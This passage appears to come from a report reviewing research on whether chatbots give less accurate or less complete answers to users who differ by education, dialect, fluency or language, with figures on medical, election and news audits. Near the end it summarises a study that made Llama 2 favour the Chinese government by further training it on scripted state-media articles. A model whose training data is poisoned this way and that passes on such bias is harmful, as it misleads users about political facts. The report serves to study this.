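Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, used a prompt less open to this confusion. They told the model it was a helpful assistant and added one line about the user, such as their education, religion or age. Across 18 such identities, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA varied by at most 3.8 points. It varied most with education. Their main measure, the average distance from the mean, shows how unequal the answers are but not which users get the worse ones.

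### Possible explanations

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that models may have absorbed from their training data many native speakers' prejudice against non-native speakers. They also suspect that training on human feedback contributes. Raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, which could teach models to give less accurate answers to people who seem uneducated. The same training might also teach models to withhold answers that could mislead someone.

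They tested none of these explanations. GPT-4 and Llama 3 lost accuracy for less educated users mainly on the TruthfulQA questions that target models' known weaknesses, which fits the idea about raters, but Claude did not show this pattern.

Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that a description of the user changes a model's answers more than its underlying knowledge. They trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using Llama 3.3's internal activity. The classifier was right 86% to 87% of the time whoever the user claimed to be, while the model's own answers varied more. Part of the classifier's consistency may come from averaging over ten places in the network.

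### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the biography experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest test is in *MIRA*, by Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied moles. They worded each of 60 low-risk health questions in many ways, some with accurate medical terms and clear structure and others in the looser language of someone with low health literacy. They gave 4,320 versions to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

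The models almost never avoided a question, which is a large change from Claude 3 Opus. Two medically trained reviewers checked 230 answers and found no factual errors, though with a sample of that size the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.3%. The questions covered well-documented subjects like vaccines and hives, however, and the models might treat users less equally on harder ones.

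The answers differed in what they left out. An LLM judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how much important information it omitted or weakened. Low-literacy wording worsened the score by an average of 0.12 points, and did so for all five models. Informal language alone had no such effect. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.79 points, so a patient who struggles with medical language would gain far more by switching from the worst model to the best than by learning to phrase questions in medical terms.

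### Typos and tone in patients' messages

Most people reveal their background through how they write. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways while trying to preserve the medical facts. They added typos and extra spaces to imitate people with limited English or little experience of computers. Other changes made the patient sound anxious or dramatic, or changed the patient's gender. The researchers checked whether four models, including GPT-4, changed their advice about managing at home, seeing a clinician or getting a test or other resource. Models' advice can vary even when the message is identical, so they subtracted that variation.

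Dramatic, colourful language had the largest effect, changing the advice about managing at home in an extra 13% of cases. Typos changed it in 7% and extra spaces in 6%. Some of these changes were dangerous because the models wrongly switched to telling patients to look after themselves. Colourful language raised the rate of this error by 5.9 percentage points, extra spaces by 3.1 and typos by 1.8.

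Yet overall accuracy on these messages did not change, presumably because the models sent fewer healthy people to a doctor. Of the four factors, *e* stayed the same while *L* probably rose, because wrongly keeping a sick person at home is usually worse than sending a healthy one to a doctor.

In a second test, on exam-style cases, typos lowered the accuracy of the models' diagnoses by about 7 points. But swapping the patient's gender or writing everything in capitals lowered it by about as much, so the models seem sensitive to changes in the text generally. Gourabathina and colleagues say they set out to show that answers change, not that they reliably change in one direction.

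A follow-up supports that caution. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians. GPT-4o was about as accurate as the physicians on the original messages (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the patient used colourful language. This time the models tended to recommend unnecessary care, and altering the messages often strengthened that tendency. A patient who writes dramatically might therefore be given an unnecessary appointment rather than miss a needed one.

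The researchers also looked separately at cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same after the rewording. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average and Qwen2.5 lost 13, while the physicians barely changed. This is good evidence that the models were reacting to style. It isn't a fair comparison with physicians, though, because the cases were chosen for the stability of the physicians' verdicts. In an earlier comparison, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), clinicians changed their recommendations more than the models did when a case was presented as a summary or a conversation, so a patient who writes badly may not get more consistent treatment from a human.

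### Dialect and fluency

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used grammatical rules to convert questions from standard American English into six other varieties of English. For instance, "She is always studying" became "She always be studying" in African American English. They report accuracy losses of up to 20%, but this figure covers only questions the model had answered correctly in standard English, so rewording could only lower accuracy, not raise it.

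Across all the reworded questions, the losses were smaller. GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models, lost between 0.7 and 2.3 points in African American English, depending on the test, and between 1.6 and 3.1 in Singaporean English. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rewording the questions in African American English made about 8% of the model's right answers wrong. Overall accuracy fell by only 2.3 points because other answers changed from wrong to right, roughly six for every ten that changed the other way.

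Real speakers may lose more than this, since Pan and colleagues cite evidence that models do worse on dialect written by people than on dialect generated by rules. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) makes the same criticism of synthetic text. It also found that five of six models, given one real tweet in African American English, favored continuing it in standard English. This may annoy users, but it does not make an answer wrong. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that even Claude Opus 4.1 struggled to identify varieties of English, and infers that a model that can't do this cannot reliably understand the user. That does not follow, since many people can answer a Nigerian's question without being able to place the accent.

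To study how chatbots answer people who learned English later, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, translated real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency and gave them to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Improving one aspect of fluency by a point on a four-point scale raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five, depending on the aspect. Making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21. Going from the worst level to the best on the most important aspect would therefore help about as much as making the model a hundred times larger.

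Two things make this less worrying. First, the tasks involved writing, such as drafting a letter or a story, so a worse answer was often only duller. Second, one of the aspects that mattered most was content, meaning how relevant and fully developed the ideas in a request are. Thinner content gives the model less information about what the person wants, so even an unbiased assistant would do worse with it. The researchers tried to hold the meaning constant, but people who checked 100 translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for preserving it.

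### Chatbots that remember the user

Few people describe their background before asking a question, but a chatbot with memory may add those details itself. Poole-Dayan and colleagues worry that ChatGPT's memory, which carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next, could make their artificial set-up common in everyday use.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models stored profiles of advantaged or disadvantaged users, then asked what people in short stories were likely to feel. The stories had nothing to do with the user, so the profiles should have made no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91% without a profile, 80% with an advantaged user's and 77% with a disadvantaged user's, so most of its drop came from having a profile at all. DeepSeek-R1 scored 85%, 82% and 77% under the same conditions. Some smaller models showed no gap between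 the two groups, and one, Qwen2.5 7B, did better for disadvantaged users.

Models are also bad at ignoring irrelevant details they have stored about a user. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), people correctly disregarded an irrelevant stored preference 86% of the time, while models did so between 6% and 38% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which focused on cases where memory substantially changed the answer, annotators preferred the answer written without memory 41.9% of the time and the one written with it 38.7% of the time. A stored detail about someone's schooling could therefore plausibly affect an answer about tax or medicine, but there appears to be no published test of whether chatbots with memory give less accurate factual answers to less educated users.

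### Does the error rate depend on the user?

Chatbots can give some users worse answers than others, but the gap varies greatly between models. In the test with matched biographies, Claude 3 Opus failed to give the right answer to 5.9% of the educated American's science questions and 30.7% of the less educated Iranian's. GPT-4 failed on 4.6% for both users.

A small loss of accuracy can also mean a large relative increase in *e* when a model is usually right. When GPT-4's score on SciQ fell from 96% to between 93% and 94% for people with little schooling, its error rate rose from 3.8% to between 5.9% and 6.9%, a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. That is about the same as the gap in the invented example of Ruth and Daniel. African American English raised GPT-4o-mini's error rate on MMLU by a similar number of points, from 28.5% to about 31%, but this was an increase by a factor of only 1.1.

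Current chatbots most likely give modestly different answers to different people who ask the same question, and the answers differ more in what they leave out than in what they get wrong. This is a guess based on one audit of easy health questions, and a similar audit of hard questions could overturn it.

People with different backgrounds also ask different questions. Someone who doesn't know that calf pain after a long flight can signal a blood clot may ask about the pain without mentioning the flight. Even a model that treated everyone identically would then give them a worse answer, and experiments that use the same question for every user can't detect this.

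## Are errors more common and harder to catch outside English?

The experiments with biographies, typos and dialects all used questions in English, even when they concerned people who had learned English as a later language. Many people would rather ask in another language, and chatbots will usually reply in it. The answer might be worse, or the reader might be less able to tell that it is wrong. These problems need not occur together. A Zulu speaker with some English may get a worse answer in Zulu but be more likely to notice its errors, because she reads Zulu more easily.

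### Voters asking in English and Spanish

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that works against extremism, tested whether chatbots' answers about American elections are worse in Spanish than in English. Its September audit, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), put the same questions to six chatbots in both languages. For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as whether residents can vote by mail, and five that rested on a false or misleading claim. They collected 2,400 answers in June, with web search switched on.

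The researchers first compiled a full reply to each ordinary question from official sources, including deadlines and exceptions. A language model flagged possible problems in the answers being tested, and seven analysts then graded every answer by hand. They marked an answer incomplete if its core was right but a voter who followed it might still miss a deadline, lose a ballot or be turned away at the polls.

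In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. Outdated or inaccurate answers made up 12% in English and 18% in Spanish, so if only those count as wrong, *e* was 1.5 times as high in Spanish. Counting incomplete answers as wrong too gives nearly the same ratio, with 29% wrong in English and 45% in Spanish.

About two-thirds of the decline from English to Spanish came from omissions. Spanish answers were at least as long as English ones, but more often left out a deadline, an accepted form of identification or the option of a provisional ballot, and voters are unlikely to notice such omissions. Asked in Spanish whether people in a given state could vote by mail, the chatbots gave a complete and accurate answer 42% of the time, 35 percentage points less often than in English.

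The choice of chatbot mattered more than the language. GPT-5.5's answers were accurate and complete 89% of the time in English and 82% in Spanish, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate fell from 64% to 40%. GPT-5.5 did better in Spanish than four of the other five chatbots did in English. Its drop of 11 answers out of 150 could be chance, but DeepSeek's drop is too large to be chance.

The gap almost vanished on the loaded questions, where the chatbots refuted the false claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. De la Fuente and colleagues think chatbots do well on old fraud stories because journalists have debunked them so often, and they warn that chatbots might do worse on newer or more local rumours. The Spanish refutations were harder to verify. One in six contained no links, compared with about 3% in English, and fewer pointed the reader to an official source (69% against 81%).

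The audit has several limits. The researchers asked each question only once, although a chatbot can answer differently the next time. They chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, which probably lowered scores in both languages more than it changed the gap between them. They also tested five of the six chatbots through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards in the consumer apps.

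Those safeguards don't always work equally well in both languages. In 2024, Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reported on a test of five models with 25 questions, run with academic researchers and the fact-checking group Factchequeado. After seeing the results, Anthropic said it had adjusted its systems so that Spanish questions would better trigger a pop-up directing voters to reliable information.

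In that test, 52% of Spanish answers and 43% of English ones contained something inaccurate. With 125 answers in each language, this difference could be due to chance. The scores also can't be compared directly with ISD's, because the fact-checkers counted a broken link as an inaccuracy and the models answered different questions.

Some of the older mistakes were easy to spot. In Arizona, a "federal only voter" is someone who has not documented their citizenship and can vote only in federal elections. Llama 3 wrongly connected the term with Puerto Rico and Guam when asked about it in English, and described voting in Mexico when asked in Spanish. Someone in Phoenix would probably notice that an answer was about the wrong country, but would be less likely to catch a mistake that ISD found in 2026. Most of the chatbots gave Arizonans five business days after the election to fix a mismatched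 signature on a mail ballot, but the law allowed five calendar days. For a Tuesday election, the real deadline was Sunday and the chatbots' deadline was the following Tuesday.

### Medical questions in Swahili, Zulu and Hausa

Spanish is among the languages with the most text online. If models are less accurate in languages with less text to learn from, the gap should be wider in Swahili or Zulu. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages. Two medical experts fluent in English and the other language checked every translation, which matters because a bad translation can make a good model score poorly.

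The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one part of the test, 75 multiple-choice questions from medical exams.

| Model | English | Spanish | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 96 | 97 | 97 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99 | 99 | 88 | 89 | 79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85 | 80 | 81 | 69 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76 | 75 | 69 | 43 | 23 |
| MedGemma 27B | 85 | 61 | 71 | 59 | 53 |

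Differences of a few points mean little with only 75 questions, but the broad pattern also appears in the rest of the multiple-choice and reasoning questions. For the five proprietary models, average accuracy was only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six languages with more text. Most of the open models and medical models, such as MedGemma, lost far more, so medical training did not prevent the drop.

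Those averages hide some large changes in *e*. Claude Opus 4.8 got 1 of the 75 exam questions wrong in English and 16, about a fifth, wrong in Zulu. This was the biggest drop in accuracy for any proprietary model on any part of the test, so it is not typical.

Some low scores, however, reflect failures a user would notice rather than convincing wrong answers. On another exam, one version of the open model Qwen3 scored 1% in Zulu, far below random guessing, so it must often have failed to pick any of the options.

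The test also included questions that needed written answers, which an LLM judge scored out of 5. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the languages with more text and 4.35 in the others, while all eight open and medical models did worse in the second group. Across all ten models tested on these questions, half the Swahili answers and 64% of the Zulu ones had problems with medical terms. Major fluency problems were nearly as common, and 31% of the Zulu answers were partly or wholly in another language.

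GPT-5.4's equal scores are encouraging, but the judge that gave them may not be reliable. Chen and colleagues compared the judge with medical experts and found good agreement in Thai but almost none in Japanese, where the agreement statistic was 0.11 (1 is perfect agreement). They did not make the comparison in Swahili or Zulu.

Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, used human raters for Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. They wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, in English and Hausa. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment. The right answer is no, because stopping early promotes drug-resistant infections.

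Two Hausa speakers scored each answer on a scale where 2 meant correct, 0 meant wrong or unintelligible, and −1 meant actively harmful. Five small models that can run on an ordinary computer averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The one frontier model, accessed through Google's Gemini service, averaged 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, and gave no harmful answers in either language.

The small models failed in different ways. One medical model usually returned nothing at all in Hausa, and Llama 3.1 sometimes replied in Swahili, an unrelated language. Others gave confident but medically wrong answers in Hausa, which a patient is much more likely to act on. The two raters disagreed about what counted as harm, mostly over garbled answers to emergencies. One rater counted these as harmful because the patient never learned that she needed help. In the first count, 38% of the small models'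 Hausa answers were rated harmful. A rule that the researchers adopted afterwards reduced this to 25%.

The study is small, with 128 answers, and neither rater had clinical training. The manuscript also looks unfinished, since its references to the Nigerian treatment guidelines still contain reminders to verify the edition and year. But the drop for the small models is so large, and so similar to what Chen and colleagues found, that it is probably real. Oladimeji and colleagues say that these are the models people in poor areas actually reach, but they give no figures on how many patients use them. A Hausa speaker with a phone signal may be using a frontier model instead.

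Real messages in Hindi and other Indian languages also differ from translated exam questions because people often type them in Roman letters. *Script Gap* (2025) compared how models sorted messages to an Indian maternal-health charity in Roman and native scripts, and estimated that the difference could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at that charity alone.

The best evidence from ordinary users is already old. Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, collected questions in Nepali from more than 9,000 people in late 2023 and early 2024. Experts judged only 35.1% of GPT-3.5's answers to be accurate, adequate and free of serious gaps. The study had no English comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the problem was due to language. But the experts did mark an answer down if it recommended a contraceptive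 that people can't buy in Nepal, a kind of error that translated exam questions miss.

### A result against the simple story

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 11 small open models on over 51,000 questions in 30 languages. Hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported, were not more common in languages that appear less online, although they would be if scarce text caused errors. The share of hallucinated text was lowest in Sindhi (5.8%), which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, and highest in Hebrew (16.8%).

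No team could check that many answers by hand, so the researchers trained a program to flag false words and corrected for its mistakes:

*hallucination rate = (P × H) / (R × N)*

Here *N* is the number of words in the answers, *H* is the number the program flags, *P* is the share of flagged words that are false, and *R* is the share of false words that the program flags. (Strictly, the program counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Suppose the program flags 100 words out of 1,000, *P* is 60% and *R* is 75%. Then 60 of the flagged words are false. Those 60 are 75% of all the false words, so the answers contain 80 false words, a rate of 8%.

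The correction depends on the accuracy of the estimates of *P* and *R*. For most languages, these came from texts in which GPT-4 had inserted mistakes. Human annotators checked five languages, including Arabic and Turkish, and gave similar results, but all five have plenty of text online, and Sindhi was not among them.

The questions also differed between languages. The researchers drew them from each language's own Wikipedia, so the Sindhi questions may simply have been easier. And the rate measures only the truth of what a model wrote, so a short answer that leaves out everything difficult scores well. The models wrote shorter answers in languages they were weaker in. But the longer answers in better-documented languages contained more false words in total, even when the rate was the same.

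Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found the opposite pattern. They gave five open models a Wikipedia passage and a question about it, then used another trained program to look for unsupported words in the answers. Qwen3 14B produced at least one unsupported word in 2% of its English answers, 12% of its Danish ones and 26% of its Icelandic ones. Even the best model for Icelandic had a rate of 18%, compared with 1% in English. They acknowledge that their program may raise more false alarms in smaller languages, and unlike ul Islam and colleagues, they did not correct for this. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi's *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier comparison of biographies in 19 languages, also found differences between languages with a lot of text and those with little.

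The medical exams are better evidence than any of these estimates because they use the same questions in each language and have known answers. The results suggest that the amount of text available in a language affects accuracy but doesn't predict it well on its own. Models scored about 6 points lower in Thai, Japanese and Chinese than in English, even though Thai has much less text than the other two. They scored 15 points lower in Swahili and 29 points lower in Zulu.

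### How people read "I think" and "definitely"

Someone who asks a question in Zulu can usually read Zulu well, so she may notice that something is wrong if the answer is full of odd grammar and misused terms. The danger is greater when the answer reads smoothly, because she then has to rely on her knowledge of the subject, on other sources, or on how confident the answer sounds.

Confidence is hard to compare across languages. Japanese speakers routinely soften statements with words like "maybe" or "I think", while German and Mandarin speakers use more emphatic phrases. If people say "I think" even about things they know, readers will learn not to take it as a warning that the statement may be wrong.

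Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) found in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that models pick up each language's habits of expressing certainty. They told GPT-4o and two Llama models to answer multiple-choice questions in five languages and to include a phrase showing how sure they were. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases were hedges, whereas in Mandarin 80% expressed strong certainty. When GPT-4o sounded certain, it was wrong more often outside English, with an error rate of 11% in English, about 15% to 16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin.

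The researchers then tested how people read such phrases. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages and showed them hard geography questions, half in English and half in the other language. Participants saw only the opening of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer. Because each person did the task in both languages, a difference between the languages can't be due to one group being more trusting.

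| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong when GPT-4o sounded certain | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| People relied on answers that sounded certain | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Both, if independent | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row multiplies the first two to estimate how often a person would rely on a wrong answer when the model sounds certain. The risk is highest in Japanese, at 1.6 times the English figure. The model's higher error rate contributes more to that difference (a factor of 1.3) than readers' greater reliance on its answers (a factor of 1.2). In French and German, people relied on confident answers less than in English, and the risk was higher only because the model was wrong more often. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people are generally more trusting outside English.

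People were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, so the frequent hedges in Japanese answers protected readers less than an English speaker might expect. But the 11.7% applies only to answers that sound certain, which are less common in Japanese, so the difference in risk between the two languages across all answers could be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

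Participants never saw the answers, so they could not use their knowledge of geography. The experiment measures how people read phrases of certainty, which is only part of noticing an error. It also made the models use such phrases, whereas chatbots usually just state the answer. Plain statements may be worse, because people relied on them even more than on emphatic ones.

### Translations the user cannot read

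People who use machine translation often cannot read the output, so they cannot check it themselves. A physician who prints hospital instructions in Chinese may know the medicine thoroughly and still be unable to read the page.

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, each with a Chinese version from Google Translate, and decided whether they would give the translation to a patient. Three bilingual physicians had already judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate. The researchers deliberately chose error-prone sentences, so 13 in 28 is not a normal error rate.

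In a 2019 evaluation, 8% of the sentences Google translated into Chinese and 2% of those it translated into Spanish risked significant harm to the patient. If such errors fell independently, a sheet of ten sentences would contain at least one 57% of the time in Chinese and 18% in Spanish. Translation has probably improved since then, but even small error rates add up quickly over a page.

The physicians first decided without help, then saw the same sentences again with one of two aids. One group saw a program's assessment of how well the translation preserved the meaning. The other saw a backtranslation, in which Google Translate turned the Chinese back into English. Backtranslation is an imperfect check because the second translation can introduce new errors or correct old ones, but it gives physicians text they can read.

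The program's verdicts improved the physicians' overall score, which gave more weight to decisions they felt sure of. Backtranslation did not improve the score, but it was much better at exposing dangerous mistakes. For one mistranslated instruction about taking antibiotics, 94% of the backtranslation group held the translation back, compared with 53% of the group that saw the program's verdicts. The program had rated two of the nine riskiest translations as consistent with the original, so physicians who trusted it had little reason to hold them back.

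Some of this advantage may have come from physicians with backtranslations being more suspicious of all translations. They did worse than the other group on translations that were fine, and a physician who withheld every translation would catch every error. Backtranslation also didn't always help. For one sentence, which told the patient to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin, only 31% of physicians with a backtranslation withheld the faulty Chinese version.

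Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, ran a similar experiment with 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Participants judged whether translations of 20 sentences about COVID-19 were safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Half were safe and half contained errors that called for a bilingual reviewer. Each participant decided alone, then again with one of four aids:

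- coloured highlights on suspected errors in the Spanish text
- a short assessment of the translation by a language model
- a backtranslation
- a table of questions about the content, answered once from the English original and once from the backtranslation.

The table worked best. People who used it made the right decision 76.5% of the time, well above the 50% expected by chance, but they were still wrong almost a quarter of the time. The highlights did not reliably help, probably because they marked words that participants couldn't read.

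The language model's written assessments improved decisions somewhat, but participants also switched from a right decision to a wrong one more often after reading them than with any other aid (13% of cases, compared with 7% to 8% for backtranslations and tables). Yet they rated the assessments just as helpful as the backtranslations and tables. Fluent explanations were similarly persuasive in the mole experiment. A table showing two different answers to "How long should I isolate?" lets people find the discrepancy themselves, whereas a written assessment is another AI output they have to take on trust.

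With every aid except the written assessments, participants were better at recognizing good translations than bad ones. Most translations in daily life are good, but half of those in the experiment were faulty, and participants may have missed some bad ones because they had learned to expect good ones.

In both experiments, the person deciding whether to use the translation was not the person an error would harm. If a physician accepts a faulty sentence, the patient may take the wrong dose. In the formula, *f* depends on both the physician and the patient, while *L* falls on the patient alone. The patient can read the Chinese but may not be able to read the English original, and if the sentence is fluent, she has little reason to doubt it. Ki and colleagues point out that backtranslation would not suit a reader in her position. Neither they nor Mehandru and colleagues tested such a reader.

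## What happens when people have few other sources to check against?

A patient who cannot read the English original of her discharge instructions can still catch a mistranslated dose by asking a pharmacist. Other sources can make up for not knowing the subject or the language, so people with few such sources probably follow more wrong answers.

Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his tap water is safe again after a flood. The local paper might report that the council has since changed its advice. A web search might turn up the council's notice, with its date and the streets it covers. A doctor would ask whether he has a baby at home, which he had not thought to mention. He can also run the tap and check for himself. If the water is brown, he will know it isn't safe, but clear water could still be unsafe.

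Each of these checks catches mistakes the others may miss. If his town has no newspaper, he may never hear that the advice changed. If he cannot search, he cannot find out whether the notice covers his street. Without a doctor, nobody asks about the baby. If he is blind, he needs someone or something to describe the water.

Web search is also becoming a less independent check on chatbots. In a nine-country survey (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*), 57% of people had seen AI-generated answers or summaries in a search engine in the past week. Someone who looks up a chatbot's claim may therefore see another AI's answer first. People who use AI for information also said they now use search engines and news less.

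### Checking a chatbot's account of the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), one of the largest tests of how chatbots handle news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions ranged from where Elon Musk is from to how Donald Trump calculated his tariffs. Each prompt asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers collected in May and June 2025.

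Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem, though not necessarily a false claim. The most common problem was sourcing (31%), which includes giving no link and citing a page that does not support the claim. Significant inaccuracies affected 20% of answers, and 14% lacked context that a non-expert would need. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, while the other three chatbots averaged 34%.

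Bad sourcing most harms readers who don't already know the story. ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. According to its source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. Anyone who opened the source could have spotted the mistake. Gemini's answer to Radio France about whether Musk had given a Nazi salute was harder to check. It presented a satirical radio segment as fact and linked to a video from another news organisation that contained none of the information.

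The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. Each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers, but chance alone would have produced a narrower range, roughly 36% to 54%. Some journalists may have graded more strictly than others, and the EBU warns that it did not design the study to compare countries or languages. Counting links requires less judgment, and chatbots included them more reliably in English than in other languages. The broadcasters also had a stake in the results, because they want AI companies to credit their work and link to it more prominently.

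Chatbots have improved since the BBC's first test, in which 51% of answers had a significant problem, compared with 37% in the BBC's share of the later test. In February 2026, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots with 2,100 questions about the day's news, in six regions and languages. Many chatbots got over 90% of the multiple-choice questions right, but they did worst in Hindi and lost much of their accuracy when a question rested on a slightly false premise. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet, so someone who reads only Hindi could not have checked many of the sources.

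States United's *AI and Elections* reports even better results on questions from American voters. In late 2025, 6.9% of answers from Google's AI and 8.2% of answers from ChatGPT contained factual errors, and by early 2026 the rate was zero for both. But the audit of election answers in English and Spanish found outdated or inaccurate answers in both languages in June 2026, so the zero error rate does not apply to every chatbot and every set of questions.

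### Citations that look convincing

A reader with no time to open the links may judge them by how good they look. In May 2026 Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, reported the results of asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). About 30% of the answers contained at least one verifiable factual error, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors.

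This could happen simply because answers with many citations contain more claims. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with 5 claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error and an answer with 20 has about a 33% chance, even though each claim is equally reliable. The reported finding does not rule this out. If length is the explanation, a reader who wants a single fact is no more likely to get a wrong one from an answer with many citations, but a reader who accepts the whole answer because it has many good links will still absorb more errors.

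Forum AI used LLM judges, which it adjusted until they agreed with a consensus of experts 86% of the time. A fair number of the errors they found may therefore be disputed. The company also has an interest in finding mistakes, because it promotes these judges as much better than ordinary ones. The result is still plausible, because citations that only seemed relevant led even physicians working in dermatology to abandon correct answers.

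### Who gets news from chatbots

Surveys suggest that people who already follow the news closely are the most likely to use chatbots for it. They probably have more to check an answer against than most people, so these errors may not fall mainly on the readers least able to catch them. Across the countries covered by the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 19% of people who are extremely interested in news use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those who are not very interested. Overall, 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call AI their main source.

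The youngest group is also more likely to use chatbots for news than the oldest (17% against 5%). Use has grown fastest in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe. The Reuters Institute's analysis does not break the figures down by education, which would be more useful here than age.

In the United States, Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found that 9% of adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes and 75% never do. In Britain, Ponsford's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026) reports that one in five people use AI to access news, according to a survey by the regulator Ofcom. The surveys asked different questions, so the gap between the two countries may be smaller than it looks.

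The Reuters Institute found that 4% of people surveyed across 27 countries say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story, compared with 19% for search engines. Only 9% of those surveyed used chatbots for news, so the share among chatbot news users is around 44%. Reeves (2026) gives a lower figure in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, where one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. These figures are all self-reported and may be too high, since many people like to think of themselves as careful readers.

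Chatbot users who click on links are more likely than search or social media users to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source, so some of them are checking. In Simon's survey, however, 75% of those who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. Asked why they use AI, 64% mentioned faster and easier answers, and only 21% said they got more reliable information from it than elsewhere. For people who use a chatbot to save time, checking its answers uses up some of the time saved.

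The Reuters Institute found that a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. This use ranks highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, which score low on press freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. Checking the press this way works badly if the chatbots were trained on that same press.

### When the chatbot and the newspapers share an error

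A government that controls the newspapers also shapes much of the text that developers collect from the web to train models. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced how this happens in China. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and nearly 200,000 more from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for documents that shared long stretches of wording with these articles.

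About 3.1 million documents (1.64% of the total) matched, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. For some political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most of the official wording had spread to other pages, where neither a developer nor a reader could easily recognise it.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, a small open model, on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the model trained on 64,000 articles answered that China was a democracy. Further training on random Chinese web text also made the answers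 more favourable, but less so.

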